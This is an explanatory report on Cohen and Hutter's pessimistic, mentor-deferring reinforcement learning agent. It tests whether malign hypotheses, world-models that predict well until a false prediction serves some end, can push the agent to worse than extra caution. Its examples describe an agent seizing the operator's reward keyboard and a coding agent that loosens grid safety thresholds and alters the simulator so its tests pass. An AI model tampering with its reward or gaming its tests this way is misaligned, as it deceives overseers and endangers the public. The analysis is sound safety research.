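# Can malign hypotheses do more than make a pessimistic, mentor-deferring agent cautious?

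## The pessimistic agent, its mentor and the hypotheses that might mislead it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to choose actions that earn more reward. An agent that is unsure how its environment works usually weighs each plausible account of the environment by its probability and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. A pessimistic agent instead judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible account predicts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent of this kind and give it a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions in the agent's place.

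A familiar problem in AI safety is that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so designers cannot forbid each one by name. Cohen and Hutter therefore want an agent that avoids failures its designers never described. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event on its own initiative, and that in the long run it does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. The agent is theoretical. Except in very simple cases, no computer could carry out the calculations that define it, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a pattern for practical approximations.

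The design also seems to address a stranger worry. An agent that uses a vast collection of hypotheses about the world may have some that predict well for years and then mislead it at an important moment. If the agent always plans for the worst, such a hypothesis should only be able to lower its estimates, but whether this holds depends on the details of how the agent is defined.

### World-models, updating and value

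At each discrete step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the record of all earlier actions, observations and rewards. A *world-model*, or hypothesis, is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on the history and the action. ν stands for any world-model, and μ for the *true model*, which generates the observations and rewards the agent actually receives.

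Cohen and Hutter let a world-model depend on the whole history. Most earlier work on cautious learners assumes a finite set of states that the agent visits repeatedly, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. In such a world, the agent can stay safe by taking only actions that the mentor has already taken from the same state. This strategy fails in a complex environment, where the exact same state almost never recurs, and in a changing one, where an action that used to be safe may have become dangerous.

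The agent does not know which world-model is true. It starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis ν a weight w(ν) above zero, with the weights adding up to 1. After each step it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what then happened and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Each result is the hypothesis's *posterior weight*. For example, if two hypotheses have weight 0.5 each and gave an observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities moves them to 0.9 and 0.1.

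The relative weights of two hypotheses change only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes. If they have assigned the same probabilities to everything so far, their weights keep the ratio they started with, however long the history is and however much their predictions about the future differ. Bayesian learning therefore weeds out a hypothesis only after it has predicted badly.

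A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions given the history. Its *value* under a world-model is the reward that it would collect on average from now on if that model were true, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The expectation E is taken over futures in which π picks the actions and ν produces the observations and rewards. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and the multiplier 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a policy that earns 0.8 at every step has value 0.8, while one that earns 1 now and nothing afterwards has value 0.1.

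The theorems about the agent depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true model is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. To make this assumption easier to accept, Cohen and Hutter suggest using a very large collection of hypotheses, for instance every probabilistic world-model that some computer program can approximate in a certain technical sense.

### Short programs and malign hypotheses

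A collection that large is infinite, so its hypotheses can't all have equal weights that add up to 1. The pessimistic agent can use any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight, but the classic choice for a collection of programs is the *universal prior*, also known as the Solomonoff prior, which formalizes Occam's razor. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program starts with a high weight even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe.

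In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior may favour unwelcome hypotheses, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops his argument. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then read off the typing. The second program may well be shorter, because the starting conditions of a universe can be simpler to write down than the state of one room. A third could simulate a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve and run simulations of worlds like ours. If that universe is simple enough, this program may be among the shortest that reproduce the data.

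The beings in such a program have goals, and they may work out that somebody elsewhere relies on predictions of this kind. They then have a reason to predict the person's typing correctly until a wrong prediction, if acted on, would serve them, say by leading people to build a machine that promotes the beings' goals. Xu argues that a program that switches in this way need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because its text holds only the laws, the starting conditions and the place to read the output, and the strategy arises when the program runs. Researchers dispute how much weight such hypotheses hold. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), argue that they are too complicated to be plausible, and Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses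 that the prior is not malign in practice.

A *malign hypothesis* is a world-model that predicts well until a false prediction would serve some end. Simulated beings are the best-known source of such hypotheses, but the analysis of the pessimistic agent does not depend on them. The agent's calculations use only the probabilities that a hypothesis produces, so two hypotheses with the same predictions and the same weight affect it in the same way, regardless of how they work internally.

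A malign hypothesis can mislead an agent that averages its hypotheses' predictions. Suppose the malign hypothesis has a tenth of the weight and predicts a reward of 1 for some harmful plan, while all the other hypotheses predict 0.5, and every hypothesis predicts 0.52 for the best harmless plan. The harmful plan averages 0.55, so the agent follows it. A pessimistic agent with the same hypotheses values the harmful plan at 0.5 and chooses the harmless one, because a high prediction has no effect as long as another model in the comparison predicts less. It seems that the malign hypothesis can then only lower the agent's estimates, by predicting low rewards, which leads the agent to leave a plan alone or hand the decision to its mentor. The claim under test is therefore that malign hypotheses can make a pessimistic, mentor-deferring agent more cautious but can do nothing worse.

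This is an inference from the design, not a theorem in the 2020 paper. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post, announced a later design, a learner that imitates a human and asks for help when plausible models disagree. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way to limit the number of questions the learner would have to ask. One of her assumptions was that replacing a safe prediction with a question to the user cannot make the behaviour unsafe. She accepted this for the sake of the sketch but added that it "can and should be questioned". The claim about the pessimistic agent depends on a similar assumption, that the mentor's choices do no harm whenever a hypothesis brings them about. It also requires that hypotheses affect the agent's behaviour only through the worst-case estimate, and that a lower estimate leads to a more careful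 choice. The agent's definition has to support all three assumptions.

### How the agent plans

Worst-case planning is older than this agent. In 1994 Matthias Heger described a learner that maximizes its worst-case return, and in 2003 Chris Gaskett found in experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui confined the worst case to a margin of error around estimated probabilities. Cohen and Hutter object that using a uniform margin requires rough knowledge of every state, including the failure states the method is meant to avoid. They use the posterior to set the limit instead.

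The limit is set by a number β between 0 and 1, the *pessimism level*. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to the *considered set* from the top, one at a time, until their joint weight exceeds β. If four hypotheses have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, the agent considers two of them at β = 0.8 (with a joint weight of 0.85), three at β = 0.95 and all four at β = 0.98. A hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 − β is always in the set, because the models outside it have a joint weight of less than 1 − β. The agent rebuilds the set at every step, so a model can drop out and later return.

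For each policy, the agent works out the value under every model in the considered set and keeps the lowest figure, the policy's *pessimistic value*. It then picks the policy whose pessimistic value is highest:

π^β = the policy π that maximizes [ the minimum, over ν in the considered set, of V(π, ν, h) ]

The formula treats the agent as if an opponent chose the world after seeing its plan, a likeness to game theory that Cohen and Hutter point out. They modeled their agent directly on an optimistic one that Peter Sunehag and Hutter defined in 2015, which takes a maximum over hypotheses instead of a minimum. Replacing the maximum, which drives an agent to explore, with a minimum discourages it from trying anything new.

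Once a model is in the considered set, its posterior weight no longer affects a policy's pessimistic value. A model that barely qualifies, with 6 per cent of the posterior, can determine that value just as one with 90 per cent can. Raising β makes the agent harder to convince, because more models must assign a plan a high value before its pessimistic value is high. According to a rule of thumb in the paper's informal discussion, an agent with β = 0.99 acts on a regularity in its environment once the evidence supports it with more than 99 per cent confidence.

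The same discussion illustrates what taking the minimum is supposed to achieve. An operator enters the agent's rewards at a keyboard. One world-model equates reward with whatever number someone types on that keyboard, and another equates it with the operator's satisfaction. Both fit the past equally well. Under the keyboard model, the best plan includes seizing the keyboard, and an agent that averages over the models might find it worthwhile to try this once to learn which is right. Under the satisfaction model, the seizure presumably earns little. A pessimistic agent that considers both models gives the seizure the low value and has no reason to experiment. Cohen and Hutter offer this example as motivation and do not claim that it settles the matter. The satisfaction model, which is benign, protects the operator here by predicting a low reward for the seizure, but a malign model can also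 predict low rewards.

The formula maximizes the value of following π forever and doesn't account for the possibility that the mentor will take over at a later step, so the agent plans as if it would never defer. It gives a plan no credit for good decisions that the mentor might make later, and it does not prefer a plan because it would keep the mentor available. In practice, the agent carries out only the first action of the winning policy, then repeats the calculation with one more step of history.

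The formula also uses a single worst model for the plan's entire future. An algorithm in the paper's appendix, which approximates the agent, picks the worst model again at each future step. Apart from a small error from cutting off the distant future, the resulting estimate is the same or lower, so an agent built from the algorithm could be somewhat more pessimistic than the agent in the theorems.

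### When the agent defers

A pessimistic agent acting alone could settle on a mediocre plan and never find out that better ones were safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it *defer*, or query, which means that the mentor chooses the current action and the agent learns from what follows. The definition requires only that the agent's prior include the mentor's policy among a countable collection of candidates. It doesn't require the mentor to be wise or safe, so that depends on the designers' choice of mentor.

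To judge whether deferring is worthwhile, the agent has to estimate what the mentor would do. It keeps a separate posterior over *mentor-models*, which are policies the mentor might be following, and updates it only on steps where the mentor chose the action. If the agent starts with equal weight on a mentor who always takes action A and a mentor who tosses a fair coin between A and B, three queries that all result in A raise the weight of "always A" from 1/2 to 8/9.

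The decision to defer then goes as follows at every step.

1. The agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior, so that a hypothesis with weight 0.1 comes up a tenth of the time. It draws one mentor-model from the other posterior in the same way.
2. X is the value of following the drawn mentor-model for ever in the drawn world-model.
3. Y is the best pessimistic value, the highest that any policy reaches over the considered set.
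4. Z is a fresh random number. It is always above zero, can fall as close to zero as one likes, and has some chance of exceeding 1. The paper's example is a uniform draw from the numbers between 0 and 2.
5. The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it takes the first action of its own pessimistic plan.

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the gap X − Y is at most 1. Z is uniform between 0 and 2, so when the gap is positive, the chance that Z falls below it is half the gap. If the mentor looks better by 0.4, the agent defers one time in five, and even at the largest possible gap it defers only half the time. When Y is positive and at least as large as X, the agent keeps the decision.

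X comes from one sampled world-model, while Y comes from the least favourable model in the considered set. A gap can therefore open even when the agent would do what the mentor would do, because the models differ in how well they predict it will turn out. Early on, the considered set contains many models, so the agent queries the mentor often. As evidence comes in, those models converge on the truth about the consequences of what the agent actually does, and the gap closes. Cohen and Hutter use this argument, in outline, to prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero, assuming realizability and a prior that includes the mentor's policy.

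The drawn world-model also doesn't have to belong to the considered set. In the example with four hypotheses and β = 0.95, the hypothesis with weight 0.03 doesn't affect Y, but it supplies X on three steps in a hundred. So a hypothesis can be too improbable to affect the agent's plan and still influence whether the agent follows it. A drawn model that predicts high rewards under the mentor also raises X, whereas a high prediction makes no difference to the minimum.

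The *zero condition* is the rule that the agent always defers when Y = 0. Y is 0 only when every policy has some considered model under which it earns nothing from now on. The switch is abrupt. With uniform noise, the agent acts alone at least half the time when Y is 0.001, but never when Y is 0. The proof that the agent avoids unprecedented events uses this rule to cover the case in which every available action looks worthless. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, and show that Y is then 0 only finitely many times.

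The agent can keep behaving differently from its mentor even as it queries the mentor less and less. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any level of pessimism, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so a statistical test with enough observations could tell the two apart. They find this somewhat reassuring, because the agent makes the better choice more often than the mentor does. But if the agent can improve on its mentor, the mentor's good character does not fully guarantee how the agent will behave.

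### An example with three actions

A smaller example, invented for this report, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The agent makes a single decision (γ = 0, so a plan's value is its immediate reward), and the rewards are certain. The mentor would take action A, which gives a reward of 0.8. Action B gives 0.9, and action C gives 0.5. The noise Z is uniform between 0 and 2.

Suppose the evidence has left the agent with only the true model, so the considered set contains just that model and every draw from the posterior returns it. Suppose the agent also knows that the mentor takes A. The pessimistic values of the three actions are then their true rewards. B has the highest, so Y is 0.9. The mentor earns 0.8 from A in the drawn world-model, so X is 0.8. The agent would defer only if X exceeded Y plus a positive number or if Y were 0, and neither is true. It therefore takes B, never defers,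 and earns 0.1 more than its mentor would have.

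## Why an added hypothesis can only lower the estimates, and what that proves

In the example with three actions, the agent knew the true model, took B for a reward of 0.9 and never deferred. Suppose instead that the true model has a posterior weight of 0.3, a malign hypothesis has the other 0.7, and β is 0.9. The malign hypothesis ranks first, but its weight doesn't exceed β, so the agent considers both models.

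### What an extra model does to a minimum

The malign hypothesis can't make an action look better than the true model does. If it predicts a reward of 1 for C, the pessimistic value of C is still 0.5, the lower of the two predictions. If it predicts 0.2, the pessimistic value drops to 0.2. Adding a model to a fixed considered set of any size either leaves a policy's lowest value unchanged or reduces it, so Y, the best pessimistic value, can't rise either.

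The set does have to stay fixed. A hypothesis with a large weight can also crowd another model out of the considered set, and a minimum over different models can be higher. As long as the true model keeps its place, though, a further guarantee holds. For every policy π,

[ the minimum, over ν in the considered set, of V(π, ν, h) ] ≤ V(π, μ, h)

because μ is one of the models in the comparison. The agent chooses the policy for which the left side equals Y, so its plan is truly worth at least Y. The agent may underrate the plan, but no number of malign hypotheses can make it overrate the plan.

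This floor applies to the plan that the agent makes now, which it might not carry out. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a plan gives a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step. All the considered models predict these rewards, and no other plan looks better, so Y is 0.9. After the first step, a new observation adds to the set a model that predicts zero reward for the rest of the plan, so the agent switches to a plan that gives 0.2 at every step. Measured from the first step, the value of the rewards it receives is 0.18, although the original plan would have achieved 0.9. The floor held at both steps, but it was 0.9 for the old plan and only 0.2 for the new one.

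Even so, the argument makes a good case that malign hypotheses can only make the agent cautious, since low predictions seem to lead to nothing worse than missed opportunities. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, applies similar reasoning to trained systems. In its scheme, an adversary looks for a world-model that fits the data almost as well as the best one but assigns low rewards, and the agent trains inside that model. The agent might then take seriously the idea that God hates people who ride ferries on Tuesdays. The post argues that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, "this would be a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one".

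### Low estimates without deferral

The pessimistic agent fails gracefully if the malign hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 for every action. All three pessimistic values are then 0, so Y is 0 and the agent defers to the mentor under the zero condition. The mentor takes A and earns 0.8, so the only loss is the extra 0.1 that B would have earned.

If the malign hypothesis instead predicts 0.1 for every action, A, B and C tie at 0.1, which is also Y. The agent draws the true model from its posterior three times in ten. X is then 0.8, the gap is 0.7, and the agent defers with probability 0.35. Otherwise it draws the malign hypothesis, X equals Y, and it doesn't defer. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 overall and acts alone on 89.5 per cent of such decisions.

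When the agent acts alone, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Cohen and Hutter's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent may take C, which has the lowest true value. After the malign hypothesis lowers Y from 0.9 to 0.1, the agent usually makes an arbitrary choice instead of asking for help. The floor of 0.1 still holds, since C's true value is 0.5, but it doesn't rule out any of the three actions.

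### Why a floor on reward is not yet safety

Even a high floor only concerns reward. Suppose that B yields a reward of 0.9 because it involves seizing the keyboard on which the operator enters rewards. If the considered set contains only the true model, the agent takes B, its estimate is exactly right, and the floor is as high as it can be. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, treats this danger as the main motive for pessimism. He argues that, under several assumptions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would probably have both an incentive and the ability to intervene in how their reward is provided, with catastrophic consequences.

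The problem extends beyond keyboards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a reward that only approximates what its designers want. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

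Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information about the designers' preferences a reward function must contain before maximizing it is safe. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the reward function must identify. It must identify many because any one of them may be unattainable. They suggest this could mean millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, or, in an extended version, about the value of outcomes outside its group. Real preferences are more regular than that, so the figure is only a rough indication. But the harm in their model comes from an agent that correctly predicts high rewards, so a floor on true reward can't prevent it.

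### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter base their safety guarantee on a different result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. It concerns an event E, which can be any set of histories that end in an action. E happens when someone takes an action that completes one of those histories. In a post announcing the paper, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event the agent should avoid.

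According to the theorem, the following holds for the agent's whole lifetime with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)).

If E has never happened, the agent won't take the action that makes it happen, so E can happen for the first time only if the mentor takes that action. In the formula, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model. The constant c_E is the prior weight of another model, μ_E, divided by w(μ).

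The model μ_E is the *guard model*, a copy of the true model except that it predicts zero reward forever once E has happened. Its prediction about what follows E is false, because Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. But no observation can contradict the guard model before E happens. The proof has five steps.

1. The guard model is among the agent's hypotheses. A program for it runs the true model and checks at each step whether E has happened. Cohen and Hutter let the agent's hypotheses include every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. If checking for E is cheap enough, the guard model stays within those limits too.
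2. Until E happens, the guard model and the true model assign the same probability to every observation and reward. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, and the guard model's posterior weight is always c_E times that of the true model.
3. The true model's posterior weight probably never falls very far. By a standard bound on martingales, the chance that it ever drops to (1 − β)/c_E or below is at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)).
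4. If it never drops that far, the guard model's weight stays above 1 − β until E happens. A model with this much weight is always in the considered set.
5. Any policy whose next action would make E happen has value 0 under the guard model, so its pessimistic value is 0 as well. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, Y is 0 and the zero condition makes the agent defer. In neither case does the agent itself make E happen.

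The example with three actions shows what the guard model has to achieve. Let E be the event that someone takes B, and let the malign hypothesis predict rewards of 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The guard model predicts the same rewards as the true model for A and C, but 0 for B. If the weights are 0.58 for the malign hypothesis, 0.30 for the true model and 0.12 for the guard model, then at β = 0.9 the agent considers all three. The pessimistic value of B is then 0, and the agent prefers A at 0.6. If the malign hypothesis instead has weight 0.65 and the guard model 0.05, the malign hypothesis and the true model have a joint weight of 0.95, which is above β, so the agent excludes the guard model. The pessimistic value of B is then 0.9, and the agent takes B without ever deferring.

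The proof doesn't depend on what the other hypotheses predict. A malign hypothesis that predicts a large reward for causing E can't raise the minimum above the guard model's 0. One that gives low values to the alternatives may lower Y to 0, but then the agent defers. So malign hypotheses can't break the guarantee while the guard model is in the considered set. They affect the bound only by reducing w(μ), the prior weight left for the true model.

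One level of pessimism also protects against many events at once. If the true model's weight stays above (1 − β)/c, the agent considers the guard model of every event that has not yet happened and whose c_E is at least c. The chances of failure therefore don't add up across events, and the designers don't have to list the events or know how to describe them.

The guarantee requires a very high β. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, and the check for E adds ten bits to its program, so that c_E is about 0.001 under the universal prior. To guarantee 99 per cent safety, the designers have to set β to about 0.9999999. At β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could take every action at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent starts acting. This would not help against a hypothesis that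 predicts equally well during that period. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove a similar theorem for a later agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, and consider the 2020 bound looser because it also depends on the environment's complexity.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee ends once E happens. The guard model then predicts a reward of 0, the agent receives a positive reward, and Bayes' rule reduces the guard model's weight to zero. In a comment on Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it. A second push counts as a new event with its own guard model. But the program for that model also has to count pushes, so it will usually be longer and start with less weight.

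The theorem also concerns only who takes the action that completes E. Suppose the agent opens a valve, and twenty steps later a tank bursts whatever anyone does. At that last step every action completes E, so Y is 0 and the agent defers. Under the theorem, the event then counts as the mentor's. The guard model makes such a plan less attractive, but only by removing the rewards after the burst. With γ = 0.9, the first twenty rewards can still be worth up to 0.88, so the agent might open the valve.

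Cohen addresses this limit in his post by pointing out that taking an action that eventually causes E, with at least a given probability, is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts. The theorem applies to this event if a program can check for it within the limits, but that check may be much harder than noticing a burst tank because it requires predicting the action's consequences. It also helps to choose an event that happens early. For example, "everyone is probably about to be dead" becomes true before the deaths, while it may still be possible to prevent them.

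Cohen and Hutter give a corollary, which they describe as fairly trivial, that causing E is probably never useful to the agent. More precisely, any policy that is about to cause E for the first time, now or at any later step, has a pessimistic value of 0. This is compatible with the valve example, because the rewards in that plan come before E. The proof has a gap, because it shows that the guard model is in the considered set now, but the value in question belongs to a later history, when the set may have changed. The guard model will probably still be in the set in the histories the agent actually encounters, but not in every possible one.

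The theorem also applies to good events. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent can't be the first to bring about an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, and the same is true of the 2020 agent whenever it considers the relevant guard model. Shah doubts that a method that doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Cohen shares some of this doubt, and writes that it isn't clear to him how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety.

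### How the agent compares with its mentor

If the mentor would never cause E, the theorem implies that E will probably never happen. Cohen and Hutter apply this by letting E be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives zero probability. The mentor never takes such an action, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take one before the mentor does, so the probability that the agent ever takes one approaches 0 as β approaches 1.

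This corollary requires that a program can identify, with little computation, which actions the mentor would never take. It also permits anything the mentor might do, however rarely, and a human may have some tiny chance of doing almost anything. The corollary refers to the mentor's actual policy, not to an estimate of it, and this difference matters in practice. A common method penalizes an agent when it strays from a trusted policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a Bayesian prediction replaces the trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably keeps the agent to what that policy would do.

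Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually either exceeds that of the mentor's policy or falls short by an amount that shrinks to zero. This result applies to the agent as it actually behaves, replanning at every step, so it partly makes up for the floor's limited scope. It requires the true model and the mentor's policy to have positive prior weight, but assumes nothing about the other hypotheses.

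The proof supposes that the mentor keeps having an advantage of some fixed size. The agent would then keep deferring with at least some minimum probability, and would learn what the mentor's next action leads to. Once the models the agent considers agree about that step, any remaining advantage must come from later steps. The agent would defer there too, so the same reasoning moves the advantage one step later each time. After k steps, discounting has reduced it to at most γ^k. For large enough k, this is smaller than the fixed size, so the supposition is false.

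This result compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from whatever situation the agent has reached. If the agent has done irreversible damage, the mentor would also do poorly from there, so the agent can match the mentor without undoing the damage. The result also sets no limit on how long this takes, and Ebtekar and Cohen contrast it with their own theorem, which bounds how fast the gap closes. A malign hypothesis therefore can't keep the agent below its mentor's level forever, but it could still cause a single disaster or a very long delay.

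The performance result also explains why the agent stays distinguishable from its mentor in the coin-flip example. With a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, the mentor's tosses average 3/4, so the agent's value must eventually stay close to 3/4 or above it. If a sequence starts with tails and heads never outnumber tails, its value is highest when the two alternate. With γ = 0.9, that value is about 0.737, which is too low. Eventually, counting from any tails, heads must therefore outnumber tails within a bounded number of steps, which keeps the long-run share of heads above one half.

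Let E be the event that an observer, who compares a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads, becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. E would have only a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent. A program that counts heads can recognize E, so the precedent theorem applies as long as the time limits allow the counting. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably not make the choice that convinces the observer. The mentor will probably make it, on a step when the agent defers, after the agent's own preference for heads has made the count almost high enough.

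## Whether the true model stays in the considered set

The floor under the agent's plans holds only while the considered set contains the true model, and the precedent theorem also needs the guard model there. In the example where A gives 0.8, B gives 0.9 and C gives 0.5, suppose the malign hypothesis again has a weight of 0.7 and the true model 0.3, but β is only 0.6. The malign hypothesis's weight alone exceeds β, so the agent considers only that hypothesis. If it predicts 1 for C and less for A and B, the agent takes C. The agent also can't defer, because X is never more than 1 and Y is already 1.

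The malign hypothesis has now led the agent to the worst action by predicting a high reward, which the minimum was supposed to prevent. The agent then receives 0.5 instead of 1, and Bayes' rule eliminates the hypothesis, but this is too late if the damage is irreversible.

### A bound on losing the true model

The true model can lose weight to a rival that gave the latest observation a higher probability. But the true model generates the observations, so those it assigns a low probability are rare. Cohen and Hutter make this precise by tracking the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. Whatever policy chooses the actions, the average value of this inverse at the next step equals its current value. Such a sequence is called a *martingale*, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

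Suppose the true model and one rival each have a weight of 0.5, so the inverse of the true model's weight is 2. The true model gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a green light 0.1, while the rival gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A red light raises the true model's weight to 0.75 and lowers the inverse to 4/3. A green light cuts the weight to 0.125 and raises the inverse to 8. Under the true model's probabilities, the average inverse is 0.9 × 4/3 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as at the start.

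A martingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value (Doob's martingale inequality). Otherwise a gambler could profit on average in a fair game by buying a share in the martingale and selling it once it reached c times its starting price.

The inequality limits the risk of losing the true model. A model with a weight of at least 1 − β is always in the considered set, so the true model can drop out only if its weight falls below 1 − β. The inverse, which starts at 1/w(μ), would then have to exceed 1/(1 − β), an increase by a factor of more than w(μ)/(1 − β). Therefore

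P[ the true model ever drops out ] ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ).

The bound holds over the agent's whole lifetime, whatever the other hypotheses are. Even a hypothesis that contains brilliant simulated forecasters can gain weight relative to the true model only by luck. For example, suppose that under the true model ten coin tosses are fair, and another hypothesis puts all its probability on one exact sequence. If that sequence occurs, the hypothesis gains a factor of 1,024 relative to the true model. But the chance of this is only 1 in 1,024, and otherwise the hypothesis loses all its weight.

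### Choosing β

If the true model has a prior weight of 10⁻³, keeping the risk that it ever leaves the considered set to 1 per cent requires 1 − β = 10⁻⁵, or β = 0.99999. The precedent theorem's bound has an extra factor c_E in the denominator. If the guard model has c_E = 10⁻⁶, or about twenty extra bits of program, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires 1 − β = 10⁻¹¹.

The designers don't know which model is true, so they have to guess its prior weight. The later learner that imitates a human uses a threshold α to decide which models to consult, and a low α has the same role as a high β. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen said that setting α takes only a guess about the prior weight of the true model, not separate guesses about every trap in the environment. The pessimistic agent also needs a value for c_E, which depends on how complicated the events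 are. If the designers guess either number too high, they will set β too low, and the agent's early behaviour may not reveal the mistake.

With a low β, the agent still learns in the long run. Cohen and Hutter prove in their Merging of Top Opinions lemma that, for any β between 0 and 1, all the models in the considered set eventually agree with the true model about what follows from the agent's actual behaviour. This holds because every hypothesis either converges on the truth about those consequences or loses its weight. But the lemma doesn't bound how long this takes, and it doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. A model can therefore stay in the set and be badly wrong about a plan the agent has not yet tried.

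### How a malign hypothesis can push out the guard model

Even if the true model stays in the set, an extra hypothesis can make the agent less cautious. Let E again be the event that someone takes B, and let β be 0.75. The true model has weight 0.5, the guard model has 0.3, and several lighter models share the remaining 0.2. The true model and the guard together have weight 0.8, which exceeds β, so the agent considers these two. The guard predicts 0 for B, so the agent takes A, for which both models predict 0.8.

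If a malign hypothesis is added with a weight of 0.6, the other weights shrink in proportion, to 0.2 for the true model, 0.12 for the guard and 0.08 for the rest. The malign hypothesis and the true model now have a joint weight of 0.8, so the agent stops there and leaves out the guard. If the malign hypothesis predicts the same rewards as the true model, the pessimistic value of B rises from 0 to 0.9, Y rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the agent takes B.

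The malign hypothesis changed the agent's choice without making a false prediction. A benign hypothesis with the same weight would have had the same effect. The floor also held throughout, because B does give a reward of 0.9. But if B gives that reward because it involves seizing the operator's keyboard, the agent has lost the one model that kept it from choosing B.

Raising β to 0.80 restores the guard to the considered set, because the combined weight of the other two models no longer exceeds β. The proof of the precedent theorem uses a stricter condition, that β exceeds 1 minus the guard's weight, so β would have to be above 0.88 here.

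The example is somewhat unfair to the agent because it omits the malign hypothesis's guard, a copy of that hypothesis that predicts zero reward once E has happened. The hypothesis class that the precedent theorem requires includes this guard. If the check for E adds the same number of bits to the malign hypothesis and the true model, the malign hypothesis's guard has more weight than the true model's guard whenever the malign hypothesis has more weight than the true model. The pessimistic value of B stays at 0 while the malign hypothesis's guard is in the set.

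A malign hypothesis can still weaken the protection by splitting the weight. Suppose c_E is 0.001 and the true model has a weight of 0.9, so its guard has a weight of 0.0009. If a malign hypothesis then takes 60 per cent of the total weight, the true model's guard falls to 0.00036 and the malign hypothesis's guard has about 0.0006. At β = 0.9992, the true model's guard was certain to be in the considered set before the change, but neither guard is certain to be in it afterwards.

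### What a warm-up with the mentor achieves

Cohen and Hutter suggest a warm-up in which the mentor takes every action. This can lower the β that the designers need, because they can treat the weights at the end of the warm-up as the prior for the period when the agent can act.

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.001, malign hypotheses that imitate it perfectly have a joint weight of 0.009, and the remaining 0.99 belongs to models that fail during the warm-up. After the warm-up, the true model has a weight of 0.1 and the imitators have 0.9. Keeping the risk of losing the true model to 1 per cent now requires 1 − β = 10⁻³, rather than the 10⁻⁵ needed before it. A longer warm-up would not help further, because the imitators would still outweigh the true model nine to one.

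A hypothesis can survive the warm-up by correctly predicting what follows the mentor's actions, whatever it predicts about other actions. If the mentor always takes A, the warm-up never tests predictions about B. This allows the guard models, which the agent needs, to survive, but it also allows a malign hypothesis with a false prediction about B to survive.

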